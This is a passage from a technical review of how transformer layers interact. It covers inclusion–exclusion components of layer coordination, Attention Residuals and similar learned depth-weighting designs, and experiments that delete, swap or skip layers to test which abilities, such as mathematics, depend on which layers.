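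The skip test detects C's dependence here because it leaves B running when it skips A. But it fails if C's threshold is lowered to 1.2, so that either A or B alone is enough to make C fire. C's input is 1.5 when A is skipped and 3 when B is skipped, so C fires both times and the skip test gives 0 for both pairs. The component of all three layers is then 5.5 − 11 + 5.5 − 1 = −1.

The sign matters for locating a function. A component of +1 means that C requires both layers, and −1 means that either is enough, which is redundancy. But Kim and Lim report the component's length, which is 1 in both cases. A large value therefore shows that the layers interact, but not whether they work jointly or substitute for one another. Comparing the component's direction with that of the last layer's write would help to distinguish the two.

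### The same ratio as the skip test

Every run that skips the last layer of the set cancels part of a run that includes it. What remains is a combination of the last layer's own writes under different inputs. For three layers:

$$U_{\{1,2,3\}} = w_3(F^{\{1,2\}}) - w_3(F^{\{1\}}) - w_3(F^{\{2\}}) + w_3(h)$$

Kim and Lim therefore divide the component's length by the length of what the last layer, $\ell$, writes when all the others in the set have run:

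$$\hat U_T = \frac{\lVert U_T \rVert}{\lVert w_\ell(F^{T \setminus \{\ell\}}) \rVert}$$

(They add a tiny constant below the line to avoid dividing by zero.) For A and B this gives 1/1.5, or 0.67, the same as A's effect on B in the skip test. The match holds for any two adjacent layers. If one skips layer $s$, layer $s+1$ receives $h_s$ instead of $h_s + w_s(h_s)$, and the effect is

$$E(s,s+1) = \frac{\lVert w_{s+1}(h_s + w_s(h_s)) - w_{s+1}(h_s) \rVert}{\lVert w_{s+1}(h_s + w_s(h_s)) \rVert} = \hat U_{\{s,s+1\}}$$

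Csordás and colleagues summarise this ratio by its largest value over all tokens and prompts, while Kim and Lim average it over tokens and take the geometric mean over all groups of layers. For layers that aren't adjacent, the ratios themselves also differ, because the skip test leaves the layers in between running and the connected component leaves them out.

The last layer may respond to each of the other layers separately even when the value is near 0, because responses that simply add up cancel out of every component above order 2. The value is a ratio that can exceed 1, so 0.6 doesn't mean a share of 60%. Higher orders make large values easier to reach. At order 6 the component combines 32 writes, and if these were of equal length and at right angles to one another, their combination would be about 5.7 times as long as any of them. Comparing values across orders is therefore risky, and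 Kim and Lim warn against it for their growth figures too.

### Growth during training

Kim and Lim studied seven models with 16 to 32 layers: five from the Pythia family, with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters, plus OLMo-1B and Amber-7B. The developers of all three families have published checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at intervals during training. Kim and Lim ran the checkpoints on text from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and computed $\hat U_T$ for every window of two to six adjacent layers. They stopped at six because an exact value at that order takes 64 partial runs.

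With seven models and five orders there are 35 combinations, and the component grew in all of them. The smallest increase was to 1.62 times the starting value, for Pythia-1B at order 2, and the largest to 64.4 times, for Pythia-6.9B at order 6. These are the first and last values for three of the models:

| Order | Pythia-6.9B | OLMo-1B | Amber-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.30 → 0.54 | 0.39 → 0.80 | 0.30 → 0.52 |
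| 3 | 0.11 → 0.54 | 0.19 → 0.74 | 0.12 → 0.36 |
| 4 | 0.05 → 0.66 | 0.12 → 0.79 | 0.06 → 0.32 |
| 5 | 0.03 → 0.99 | 0.08 → 0.93 | 0.04 → 0.32 |
| 6 | 0.02 → 1.40 | 0.07 → 1.08 | 0.03 → 0.37 |

The ratios at high orders are so large largely because their starting values are tiny. In an untrained model, the component roughly halves with each added layer, and training removes most of that decline. Kim and Lim found that all the ratios in Pythia-1.4B stayed close to 1 until the model had been trained on about 2.1 billion tokens, and rose after that. Their last Pythia checkpoint comes from step 64,000 of 143,000, so the Pythia figures cover less than half of training.

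Some of this growth could come from the earlier layers writing more, relative to the stream. The measure adjusts for the size of the last layer's write but not for the size of the earlier ones, so leaving out larger earlier writes disturbs the last layer's input more, even if that layer is no more sensitive than before. Tao, Cheng and Xie (2026), in *Persistent Depth Ordering amid Shifting Block-Bypass Responses in Language Model Pretraining*, found a similar effect in six training runs of the small Pythia-160M. Between steps 14,000 and 143,000, the share of predictions that changed when they skipped a layer rose from 29% to 37%, averaged over the layers. Over the same period, the skipped layer's write grew from 0.39 to 0.59 of the stream's size. When they scaled the missing writes to the same relative size at both checkpoints, the effect on the predictions fell slightly.

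In OLMo-2 7B even the unscaled effect shrank on general text, from 14.6% of predictions to 13.1%. So models don't always depend more on each layer as training goes on. Tao and colleagues measured the model's predictions rather than the writes of later layers, and their first checkpoint comes well after the components start to rise, so their experiments don't refute Kim and Lim. But they make it doubtful that the growth reflects only a closer interplay between layers. Kim and Lim leave open whether such interplay makes a model more capable or is a by-product of learning tasks that take several steps.

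### Deleting the component

A component could be large and still not affect the output, so Kim and Lim ran each model normally to the end of a window, subtracted $U_T$ from the stream at every token, and then ran the remaining layers. In the toy stream, doing this for A and B lowers the stream from 4.5 to 3.5 after layer B, so C no longer fires and the run ends at 3.5 instead of 5.5. As a control, they subtracted a random vector of the same length at the same place.

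They measured the damage as a rise in perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. A model that always split its probability equally among 20 tokens, including the correct one, would have a perplexity of 20. Deleting the component did more damage than deleting the random vector in all 35 combinations. In Pythia-6.9B, deleting the order-3 component multiplied perplexity by 809, from 19.3 to about 15,600, while deleting the random vector only doubled it.

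The margin is often much smaller. In Amber-7B, the factors are 1.8 and 1.05 at order 3, and 1.1 and 1.04 at order 4. The damage also rises and falls as the order increases. In Pythia-6.9B, the factors for orders 2 to 6 are 6.6, 809, 63, 1,472 and 1,253. Kim and Lim don't explain how they combined the windows of each order into one number, and a few fragile windows could account for the largest factors.

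A random vector is also a weak control, because models are fairly insensitive to random changes in the stream. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, rotated the stream of six models by the same angle in different directions. Rotations in directions with a meaning, such as the average difference between sentences like "He ran home" and "She ran home", disturbed later layers more than rotations in random directions. Measured by the change in output probabilities, the most sensitive directions were up to about 70 times as sensitive as the least. So although *Functional Depth Is Learned* shows that the connected component affects the model, almost anything a layer writes might pass the same test.

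*Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) proposes more realistic controls, including the difference between two real internal vectors. For Kim and Lim's question, the best comparison would probably be a piece of the last layer's write that has the same length as the joint part but doesn't depend on the other layers in the window. If deleting that piece did less harm than deleting the joint part, that would suggest the joint part matters because it depends on the layers together.

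### Are late layers independent after all?

Csordás and colleagues found that layers in the upper half of Llama 3.1 70B barely depend on one another, whereas Kim and Lim found substantial dependence in every model they tested. These findings seem to contradict each other, because both papers use the same ratio for adjacent layers.

The location of the dependence resolves part of the conflict. As Pythia-410M trains, coordination at orders 3 to 6 becomes concentrated in a band of early layers, a little above the bottom of the stack. Its most strongly coordinated window of four layers is layers 5 to 8, out of 24. In the other Pythia models and OLMo-1B, this window is even lower. This fits the idea that layers in the lower half build up results together, while those in the upper half make separate adjustments.

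Pairs of layers fit this pattern less well. The most strongly coordinated pair lies near the output in five of the seven models, for example in layers 21 and 22 of Pythia-410M. In Amber-7B, the strongest window lies between layers 27 and 30 of 32 at every window size for which Kim and Lim identify one. The last few layers are also an exception in Llama, where the writes grow again relative to the residual stream, so a strong pair near the output does not necessarily mean that the whole upper half is interdependent.

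The averages are stronger evidence, because a geometric mean drops sharply if many of the values are small. If half of Amber's adjacent pairs had a value of 0.1, the other half would need values around 2.7 to produce the model's average of 0.52. So neighbouring layers in the upper half of these seven models are very unlikely to be close to independent.

Distance between layers may explain much of what remains. Kim and Lim measured only adjacent layers in their windows, while the map for Llama 3.1 70B also includes layers that are dozens of steps apart. In *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove*, Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026) applied inclusion–exclusion to a different quantity, the increase in prediction error when they removed layers from Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 models. They set aside a few layers, mostly the first ones, whose removal alone more than doubled perplexity. Among the rest,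 removing two nearby groups of layers together increased the error by more than the sum of the increases from removing each group separately. This excess faded over a distance of about three to six layers and was close to zero beyond ten. A study of adjacent layers therefore measures interactions where they are strongest, and its averages are a poor guide to how two layers picked at random interact.

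When Su and colleagues removed three groups at once, pairwise interactions explained only 52% to 76% of the departure from a simple sum. The rest must come from all three groups interacting, which supports Kim and Lim's case for going beyond pairs. The pattern of damage suggests that some of the interaction is redundancy, because neighbours that can compensate for each other do little harm when removed singly and much more when removed together. The interactions also persisted when Su and colleagues replaced a removed layer with its average write, so they are less likely to be an artefact of skipping layers, which is also a concern for the partial runs behind $U_T$.

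The models also differ. Llama 3.1 70B has at least two and a half times as many layers as any of the seven, so each layer may change the residual stream less and affect the neighbouring layer less. Depth can't fully explain the disagreement, because Csordás and colleagues saw a similar contrast between the halves of the 32-layer Llama 3.1 8B when they looked at later tokens. Computing both the average and the maximum for every pair of layers in one model would show how much of the disagreement comes from how each paper summarises its results.

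A third method places the joint computation in different layers from the first two. In *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026) recorded the size of each attention head's output while models generated 100 tokens. For each pair of heads, they estimated how much information is available only from both together (synergy) and how much is available from either one (redundancy). Synergy dominated in the middle layers, and redundancy in the early and late ones. In Pythia-1B this pattern was absent at the start of training and emerged gradually. In several other models, disabling the most synergistic heads changed the output more than disabling random ones. These results agree with Kim and Lim's finding that training creates joint computation and that this computation matters. But in the same Pythia-1B, Kim and Lim's strongest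 windows of three and four layers are layers 3 to 5 and 2 to 5, out of 16. The synergy estimates are based on statistical patterns in the sizes of head outputs, without any intervention, so the two methods may be measuring different things.

### Why similar layers aren't always dispensable

Researchers who want to shrink a model often look for layers with similar representations, assuming that these layers repeat the same work. Kim and Lim tested this assumption with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how closely two layers match in which tokens they represent similarly. In all seven models, layer pairs with more similar representations tended to have smaller connected components. The rank correlations ranged from −0.66 in Pythia-1B to −0.19 in Pythia-6.9B, so similarity is at best a rough guide to independence.

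They then removed blocks of two, three or four adjacent layers, choosing either the block with the most similar layers or the block with the least coordination. In the Pythia models, the two choices often raised perplexity by about the same amount. Similarity was the slightly better guide, giving the lower perplexity in 12 of 15 comparisons. Low coordination led to one bad choice, since a layer that works alone can still do something no other layer does. Removing the least coordinated pair in Pythia-1B, layers 1 and 2, raised perplexity from 30.4 to 233, compared with 91 for the most coordinated pair.

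Amber-7B reverses the usual advice about similarity. Its perplexity is 11.0 when intact, and after each removal it was:

| Layers removed | Most similar block | Least similar block | Least coordinated block | Most coordinated block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55.7 | 26.9 | 23.8 | 26.7 |
| 3 | 32.1 | 25.7 | 33.3 | 34.3 |
| 4 | 49.9 | 34.8 | 40.7 | 44.9 |

At every block size, removing the most similar layers did more damage than removing the least similar ones. Across all blocks, the rank correlation with damage was positive for coordination (0.32 to 0.57), but close to zero or of the wrong sign for similarity. Coordination wasn't a reliable way to pick a block either, because removing the least similar block did the least damage of the four at sizes three and four.

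The most similar layers in Amber are also among the most coordinated. Among blocks of three, these are layers 27 to 29 and layers 28 to 30. Removing layers 27 and 28 gave a perplexity of 55.7, but removing layer 29 as well lowered it to 32.1. Layer 29 apparently raises perplexity when layers 27 and 28 are missing, as one would expect if it depends on their output.

A layer can leave the stream almost unchanged and still determine what happens later. In the toy stream, a layer that raised the value from 3.9 to 4.1 would change it by only 5%, but that would make C fire. Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, prove that for any dataset without repeated inputs, one can construct a transformer that answers everything correctly but gets everything wrong when the layer that changes the stream least is removed.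 That layer's change can be made arbitrarily small.

Their experiments suggest that trained models have milder versions of the problem. Layer 16 of an OLMo model barely changes the stream's direction, yet removing it cut accuracy by 66% on average across ten datasets. Across layers and tasks, the change a layer made to the stream's direction correlated only moderately with the loss of accuracy from removing it in Pythia (−0.46), and weakly in Mistral (−0.23) and OLMo (−0.15).

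## Models that learn how much to read from each earlier layer

A standard transformer adds up all earlier outputs with equal weight, so researchers have to remove layers to find out which ones a later layer relies on. Some newer models instead learn a separate weight for each earlier output. Their developers added these weights to make training more efficient, but the weights also appear to directly measure how much each earlier layer contributes.

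### A softmax over earlier outputs

*Attention Residuals* (Kimi Team, 2026), a technical report that Moonshot AI released in March 2026, describes a design that several groups have since extended. It counts the attention step and the MLP step of each layer as separate sources, so a 16-layer model has 32 outputs in addition to the embedding. With $v_0$ for the embedding and $v_i$ for the output of step $i$, the input to step $k$ is

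$$x_k = \sum_{i=0}^{k-1} \alpha_{i \to k} \, v_i$$

$$\alpha_{i \to k} = \frac{\exp(q_k \cdot \mathrm{RMSNorm}(v_i))}{\sum_{j=0}^{k-1} \exp(q_k \cdot \mathrm{RMSNorm}(v_j))}$$

The second line is a softmax, which turns a set of scores into positive weights that sum to 1. Each source's score is the dot product of its normalised output, called the key, with a query $q_k$. With two sources whose scores differ by 0.41, the weights are 0.6 and 0.4. Step $k$ learns its query vector in training and then uses the same one for every token. The weights still vary from token to token because the sources' outputs do.

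Normalising the keys stops an output from getting a large weight just because its vector is long. When the Kimi Team left this out of a 16-layer test model, its validation loss (the average prediction error on held-out text) rose from 1.737 to 1.743. The normalisation may include a learned scale for each entry, but *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a model with the same mechanism, points out that this scale can make some keys longer than others again.

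All queries start at zero, which gives every source the same weight. Each step normalises its input, so an equal-weight average has the same effect as the plain sum. Training therefore starts from what is effectively a standard transformer, and the model learns any preference among the sources.

### Ten sources for 27 layers

When a model is spread over many chips, keeping every output available to every later step requires a lot of communication, because the chips have to pass all of these vectors along. The Kimi Team's block version reduces this communication by adding up the outputs within each block of neighbouring layers, as a standard transformer would, and learning weights only for the sums. Each step's weights then apply to the embedding, the sums of all completed blocks, and the partial sum of its own block.

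The largest model in the report uses this version. It has 48 billion parameters, but only about 3 billion are active for each token, because its MLPs consist of many separate "experts" and each token passes through only a few. Its 27 layers form nine blocks of three, which makes ten sources with the embedding, and it was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. *Multi-Stream Attention Residuals* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Moonshot AI has since used the mechanism in Kimi K3, at the scale of a trillion parameters. In such models, layers in the same completed block always share one weight, so the weights can't distinguish between them.

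The 48B model matched a standard model trained in the same way on one of 15 benchmarks and scored higher on the other 14. The Kimi Team emphasises that the gains were largest on multi-step reasoning, such as 7.5 points on GPQA-Diamond's science questions, and smaller on tests of knowledge, such as 1.1 points on MMLU. They consider this consistent with later layers building selectively on earlier results. But the model gained only 0.7 points on GSM8K, which tests multi-step maths, and 1.9 points on TriviaQA, which tests factual recall. The gains are too uneven to show which kinds of task the extra access helps with.

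### DenseFormer and fixed weights

An earlier design, *DenseFormer* (Pagliardini, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024), adds a step after each layer that takes a weighted average of the current and past representations. It learns one weight for each representation in the average, and these weights are the same for every token once training ends. They number only a few thousand, even in a model with around 100 billion parameters. Pagliardini and colleagues reported that DenseFormer matched the perplexity of much deeper standard models, and that its weights showed strong reuse of distant layers.

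The Kimi Team could not reproduce DenseFormer's benefit. In their 16-layer comparison, DenseFormer had a loss of 1.767, against 1.766 for the standard transformer and 1.737 for Attention Residuals. They conclude that weights need to depend on the input. But when they replaced the queries and keys in Attention Residuals with fixed learned numbers, the loss was 1.749, so fixed weights achieved 0.017 of the 0.029 improvement. DenseFormer's poor result must therefore have another cause as well. It may be that DenseFormer mixes once per layer, while Attention Residuals mixes separately for each attention step and each MLP.

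### Which earlier outputs get weight

The Kimi Team published heatmaps of the learned weights for the 16-layer model, averaged over tokens. Each step generally gives the most weight to the output just before it. Exceptions include layer 4, which draws on some of the earliest sources, and layers 15 and 16, which draw on much earlier sources in the block version. The embedding keeps a noticeable weight throughout the layers, especially in the inputs to attention.

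Attention steps spread their weight over many earlier outputs, whereas MLPs concentrate theirs on recent ones. The Kimi Team takes this as a sign that attention routes information across layers and MLPs work locally. But part of the difference may simply reflect the order of steps within a layer. The output just before an MLP comes from the same layer's attention step, so an MLP that weights recent outputs heavily may only be processing what attention has just retrieved.

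Qin and colleagues published similar heatmaps in October 2026 for a 10B model with 15 layers and eight blocks. Their mechanism is more elaborate and derives four streams from each source. One is the source itself, and the other three blend it with the same source at up to 3, 7 or 11 preceding tokens. Each stream has its own query and softmax over depth, and a further set of learned weights combines the four results.

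The contrast between attention and MLPs appears here too. Attention inputs keep substantial weight on the embedding and early blocks, while MLP inputs concentrate on fewer sources. For MLPs beyond the first block, the embedding has a prominent weight in two of the blended streams but little weight in the unblended stream and the one with the widest blend. The heatmaps show the weights before the streams are combined, so a stream with a large weight on the embedding may contribute little to the final input.

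Qin and colleagues also note that several MLPs favour block 6 in two streams and block 7 in another. Block 6 consists of layers 11 and 12, so only three layers come after it, and only one comes after block 7. In a model this shallow, it is hard to tell a preference for a special block from the general preference for recent outputs.

A single weight per source also gives every part of a layer's input the same mixture. *Multi-Head Attention Residuals* (Luo, Cai and Hu, 2026) tests whether separate mixtures work better by dividing the vector into groups of entries, each with its own softmax. In a model with 1 billion parameters, the weights of individual groups differed from the average of all groups by up to 0.28. With eight groups, the loss was 0.001 to 0.028 lower than with one at all three model sizes. With 16 it was higher, and 16 groups also made the model worse in a test by the Kimi Team.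 The gains from separate weights are small, but the groups seem to draw most heavily on different layers, which a heatmap with one value per source would not show.

### What should count as a source?

In *Delta Attention Residuals* (May 2026), Luo, Cai and Hu argue that the sources in Attention Residuals are too alike. They describe each source as a running sum, meaning the whole stream as it stood after an earlier step. Neighbouring sums are nearly identical, so the softmax has little basis for weighting one above another. In a 28-layer model they trained with running sums, the largest weight fell to about 0.2 in deep layers. When they instead used only what each step or block added, which they call a delta, the largest weight stayed around 0.6.

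The criticism doesn't fit the published method. In the Kimi Team's formula, the sources are single outputs. In the block version, each source is the sum of the outputs within one block, which is the same vector as that block's delta. *Dual Attention Residuals* (2026) and *Depth Memory* (González-Martínez, Nazari and colleagues, 2026) describe the sources the same way, as do Luo, Cai and Hu themselves in their later multi-head paper. The May paper compared deltas with the researchers' own reimplementation of the method.

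When Luo and colleagues converted an already trained Qwen3-0.6B to their version of Attention Residuals, the loss immediately jumped from 2.8 to 3.96. Their version averages running sums, which changes the model because early outputs are counted more often than late ones. The loss should not have jumped if the sources had been single outputs, since weighting those equally reproduces the original model.

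Still, the question of what counts as a source matters for reading the weights. Delta Attention Residuals differs from the Kimi Team's design in another way: it keeps the ordinary sum and adds the weighted mixture on top. Suppose a step gives weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 to three sources in order of depth. The total multiplier on each individual output depends on the design:

| What the weights apply to | Embedding | First output | Second output |
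|---|---|---|---|
| Single outputs, replacing the sum | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Running sums, replacing the sum | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Single outputs, added to the sum | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.6 |

With running sums, the second output gets the smallest of the three multipliers, although its source has the largest weight. When the mixture is added to the sum, tripling a weight raises the multiplier by only a third. A layer in Delta Attention Residuals whose largest weight is 0.6 therefore doesn't necessarily have a more selective input than a layer whose largest weight is 0.2 in a model without the ordinary sum.

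### From weight to effect

Even when each source is a single output, its weight is a poor measure of its contribution. The model normalises the keys but not the vectors it mixes, so an output's contribution also depends on its length. Suppose a step gives a weight of 0.6 to an output of length 1 and a weight of 0.4 to an output of length 10. The weighted vectors have lengths 0.6 and 4. If they are at right angles, the second accounts for 98% of the mixture's squared length despite its smaller weight.

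In the 48B model, output lengths rise within each block and fall back at the start of the next, and the Kimi Team notes that they can differ greatly between whole blocks. The team also observes that some sources get a high weight regardless of the input. If such a source has very short outputs, its high weight is almost meaningless. The other sources share the small remaining weight, but normalisation scales the mixture back up, so the step receives nearly the same input as it would without the short source.

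Multiplying each weight by the length of its output would correct for this with little extra computation. The product measures the size of the vector a source contributes, which is still different from its effect, because a long vector may affect a step less than a short one does. Vectors from different sources can also cancel. If one source contributes (4, 0) and another contributes (−4, 0.6), the step receives (0, 0.6). Removing either vector would change the step's input greatly, but removing both might change it very little.

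The delivered vector also captures only the direct effect of an earlier output on a later step. The total effect includes the earlier output's influence through the layers in between. The earlier output even affects how much weight the later step gives to those layers, because the weights depend on the outputs. A high weight on the immediately preceding output may therefore reflect information that originated much earlier.

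The direct effect would be easy to test by removing a single source from a single step's input, as Csordás and colleagues did with writes in standard models. Rescaling the remaining weights to sum to 1 wouldn't affect the result, because normalisation removes the change in scale. But in their ablations, the Kimi Team and Qin and colleagues trained a new model for each variant and didn't remove individual sources from a trained one.

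The clearest evidence that small weights can matter comes from a 16-layer model in which each step could read only the embedding and the eight most recent outputs (four layers' worth). Its loss was 1.764, compared with 1.737 when all sources were available. Cutting off the distant sources removed more than nine tenths of the improvement over the standard transformer, even though each step gives its largest weight to the output just before it.

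The experiment is also evidence of how well training can adapt. Apart from the embedding, this restricted model never directly reads an output from more than four layers back, yet it predicts text about as well as a standard transformer. Its layers presumably learned to pass on the information that later layers need. The experiment doesn't show how much a model would lose if it had learned to use more distant outputs and then could no longer read them.

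### Models that can't choose

The same adaptability makes it risky to draw conclusions about models like Llama from these weights. If layer 20 of a standard transformer doesn't need what layer 3 wrote, it has to ignore that direction, or a layer in between has to cancel it by writing its negative. With Attention Residuals, layer 20 can give layer 3's output a small weight and leave it intact for other layers. The mostly negative cosines in the lower half of Llama 3.1 70B may partly reflect this kind of cancellation. A model with Attention Residuals would need less of it, so its layers could compute different things from Llama's, even if it were trained on the same text.

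Learned weights on earlier layers may not help if they are added after training. Luo and colleagues cite *DenseFormer* for the finding that fine-tuning a trained model with these weights fails because the model has already converged on a solution that doesn't use them. Their own additive version did somewhat better, raising the average accuracy of a fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B on eight benchmarks to 55.6%, compared with 55.0% for ordinary fine-tuning. Both results show whether the new connections help, but not which earlier layers the original model relied on.

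The two kinds of model also have different optimal shapes. The Kimi Team trained 25 combinations of depth, width and number of attention heads with the same compute budget. The standard transformer had its lowest loss, 1.847, when its stream's width was about 60 times the number of layers. Attention Residuals had its lowest loss, 1.802, at a ratio of about 45, which means a deeper and narrower model. Extra layers apparently help more when the model learns how much each one reads from earlier layers, so some of the independence among the upper layers of standard models may come from the fixed sum rather than from the task of predicting text. Running the skip test on the 48B model and its standard counterpart would show whether the upper layers depend on one another more when these weights are learned.

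## Removing and swapping layers, and which abilities suffer

Researchers also delete layers from a trained model, or run them in the wrong order, to test which tasks the model can still perform. Measuring how strongly two layers interact doesn't tell us this. Early studies, which mainly used ordinary text and multiple-choice questions, made most layers look nearly interchangeable. Similar removals often do far more damage to performance on mathematics.

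### Deleting one layer or swapping two

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) included a small experiment in deleting layers. Only the first layer was crucial, and deleting any other barely raised perplexity. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024), Lad, Lee and colleagues tested GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 models with 12 to 48 layers on a million tokens of varied text. They skipped a layer or swapped it with the next one, so that layer 4, for example, ran before layer 3.

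With layers skipped or swapped, the models kept 72 to 95% of their original top predictions, and most of the damage came from changes near the start and end of the network. Skipping or swapping the first layer ruined the predictions of every model, spreading probability over a great many tokens. Swapping the last two layers had a similar effect in some models, though the GPT-2 models largely kept their predictions.

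In the middle of the stack, swapping two layers did less harm than skipping one. The same is true of the toy stream, which normally reaches 4.5 before C. When A and B are swapped, B adds 0.5 and A adds 2, so the stream reaches 3.5. It reaches 3 when B is skipped and 1.5 when A is skipped.

Lad and colleagues take this as a sign that some operations commute, which means that their order makes no difference. But layers can commute without being independent. If $\delta_{ij}$ is the difference that layer $i$ makes to the write of layer $j$ when it runs first, as in Kim and Lim's connected component, then the two orders give streams that differ by

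$$F^{i \text{ first}}(h) - F^{j \text{ first}}(h) = \delta_{ij}(h) - \delta_{ji}(h)$$

A swap is harmless if both terms are zero, if they are equal, or if the difference between them doesn't affect what later layers compute. Neighbouring layers can therefore interact as strongly as Kim and Lim found and still be swapped without harm.

*Transformer Layers as Painters* (2024) describes larger rearrangements in Llama 2 7B and BERT, an older Google model that fills in missing words. Performance declined gradually when the researchers shuffled the middle layers or reversed their order. Random orders did better than the reverse order, possibly because a random order keeps, on average, half of all pairs of layers in their original sequence, while the reverse order keeps none.

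The researchers also gave every middle layer in Llama the same input, ran them all in parallel and averaged the results. Performance again declined gradually on every benchmark except GSM8K, where it collapsed. Running the layers in parallel worked better than skipping them but worse than running them in reverse. Reverse order may work better because layers can use each other's results even in the wrong order. Averaging may also contribute to the difference, because the average of ten layers' updates moves the residual stream only a tenth as far as their sum.

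### Four proposed stages

Lad and colleagues propose that models process text in four stages, which have approximate boundaries and can overlap within a layer. In the first stage, *detokenization*, early layers combine tokens into words and names. Attention in these layers focuses on nearby tokens, and one head in layer 2 of Pythia 2.8B moves information from the earlier tokens of a long word to its last token.

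During *feature engineering*, the model computes properties such as which sense of "bank" a sentence uses. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal vectors, identifies a word's sense best from the middle layers, where the logit lens still shows no confident prediction of the next token. The information is therefore available before the model seems to use it for prediction, though a probe can't show whether the model uses it.

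*Prediction ensembling* begins around the midpoint, where Lad and colleagues start to find "prediction neurons", which strongly raise the logits of a few tokens. These neurons are most common at about 85% of the depth. To test whether they work in groups, the researchers trained probes to predict whether the next word ends in "-ing". Probes that read several neurons outperformed probes that read one, and sometimes outperformed the model. This is weak evidence that the neurons work together, since a classifier with more inputs will usually do better even if the model never combines those inputs.

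In the last stage, *residual sharpening*, neurons that lower the logits of particular tokens become more common than those that raise them. Running a block of five late layers twice made the model's predictions more confident. Benchmark scores also improved when the repeated block lay at about 80 to 90% of the model's depth.

The scheme matches the pattern of damage at the ends of the stack, and its midpoint is close to where late layers in Llama 3.1 70B start to work largely independently. It is less informative about where facts are stored, because a layer in the ensembling stage could also hold them.

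### Removing up to half of the stack

Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, removed whole blocks of layers to find out where models store knowledge. They tested seven models from the Llama 2, Qwen, Mistral and Phi families, with 32 to 80 layers. For each number of layers $n$, they looked for the block whose input and output streams pointed in the most similar directions, as measured by

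$$d(h_l, h_{l+n}) = \frac{1}{\pi} \arccos\left(\frac{h_l \cdot h_{l+n}}{\lVert h_l \rVert \, \lVert h_{l+n} \rVert}\right)$$

at the last token of a text. The distance is 0 for identical directions and 0.5 for a right angle. They deleted the block with the smallest distance, which usually lay in the upper part of the stack but excluded the last layer. Then they optionally "healed" the model by fine-tuning a small set of added weights on 164 or 328 million tokens of web text.

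On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge and problem solving, accuracy stayed nearly flat as layers were removed, then fell abruptly to the 25% expected from guessing. The fall came after removing about 45 to 55% of the layers in Llama 2 models, 35% in Mistral 7B, 25% in Phi-2 and 20% in Qwen models. Healing, which is further training on web text after the layers are removed, only slightly increased how many layers could be removed before the fall, so relearning can't explain most of the robustness.

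Gromov and colleagues suggest that training may fail to make proper use of the deeper layers, or that the shallow layers may play a critical role in storing knowledge. The experiment shows that the remaining half of Llama 2 70B is enough for most of its MMLU score. This is stronger evidence than a small loss from skipping a single layer, because up to 40 layers are missing at once and can't compensate for one another. But the deleted layers may also have held copies of the same facts.

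The abrupt fall also suggests that at the threshold the model more likely loses something nearly all the questions need, such as the ability to turn an answer into the letter of the right option, than the facts themselves. If facts were spread over the layers, removing layers would probably make some questions fail before others, but a score close to guessing means that nearly all of them fail at about the same time. Consistent with this, the healed models' error in predicting ordinary text rose slowly and steadily, with no jump where MMLU collapsed.

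Gromov and colleagues report that any amount of pruning harmed performance on two other tasks, GSM8K and HellaSwag, the second of which tests choosing the most sensible continuation of a passage. They conclude that shallow layers probably matter most for knowledge, and deeper layers for operations such as mathematical reasoning.

*Llama SLayer 8B* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion about knowledge using Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. Removing shallow layers caused the largest drops on MMLU and the science questions in ARC, so the researchers treated the first half of the stack as the core area for adding knowledge. The models scored zero on GSM8K and a programming test after layers were deleted or inserted, so the researchers chose multiple-choice tests. Since scores of zero can't show which layers matter more, this comparison doesn't show where reasoning happens.

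### Which layers mathematics needs

Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, skipped one layer at a time in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They measured accuracy on the maths problems in GSM8K and MATH500 and the factual questions in TriviaQA. They tested each model's base version and three further-trained versions: one tuned to follow instructions, one trained to imitate a stronger reasoning model, and one trained by reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers.

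Maths accuracy fell by 60 to 80% without layer 23 in Qwen or layers 15 and 18 in Llama. The same layers stood out in all four versions and at every difficulty level. On TriviaQA, no layer stood out, and the largest drops were 10 to 30%. That range presumably leaves out the first layers, because the models couldn't produce coherent text without layer 1 in Qwen or either of the first two layers in Llama.

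Qwen without layer 23, by contrast, still wrote fluently, so its loss in maths wasn't part of a general breakdown of language. This is the best evidence here that a layer has a special role in one ability.

But the two tasks also differ in length. A maths solution may take 150 tokens, and an error at any of them can ruin the answer, while a trivia answer may take five. Suppose skipping one layer causes a fatal error at 0.2% of tokens and skipping another causes one at 1%, and that errors are independent. The chance of getting through without an error is then:

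| Length of answer | First layer skipped | Second layer skipped |
|---|---|---|
| 5 tokens | 99% | 95% |
| 150 tokens | 74% | 22% |

The second layer would look critical for maths and ordinary for factual recall, although the damage per token is the same in both. Testing short-answer maths problems and long-answer factual questions would separate the effect of answer length from the effect of the ability being tested.

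Even with length controlled, maths could be more fragile than factual recall. Neuropsychologists face the same problem with brain injuries, so they look for a double dissociation, in which one injury harms ability X but spares Y, and another does the reverse. Nepal and colleagues found layers whose removal harms maths much more than factual recall, but none whose removal harms recall and leaves maths intact, so their result doesn't establish that the two abilities use separate layers.

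Nepal and colleagues also examined how the clustering of different tokens' streams changes across layers. In the maths prompt, the clusters differed most from those after the first layer at around layers 20 to 25 in Qwen and 13 to 18 in Llama, close to the critical layers. The clusters changed little in the trivia prompt. Nepal and colleagues suggest that maths needs layers that mix different kinds of tokens, such as numbers and operators. They call this analysis exploratory, and it used only one long prompt per task.

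### The same questions, scored differently

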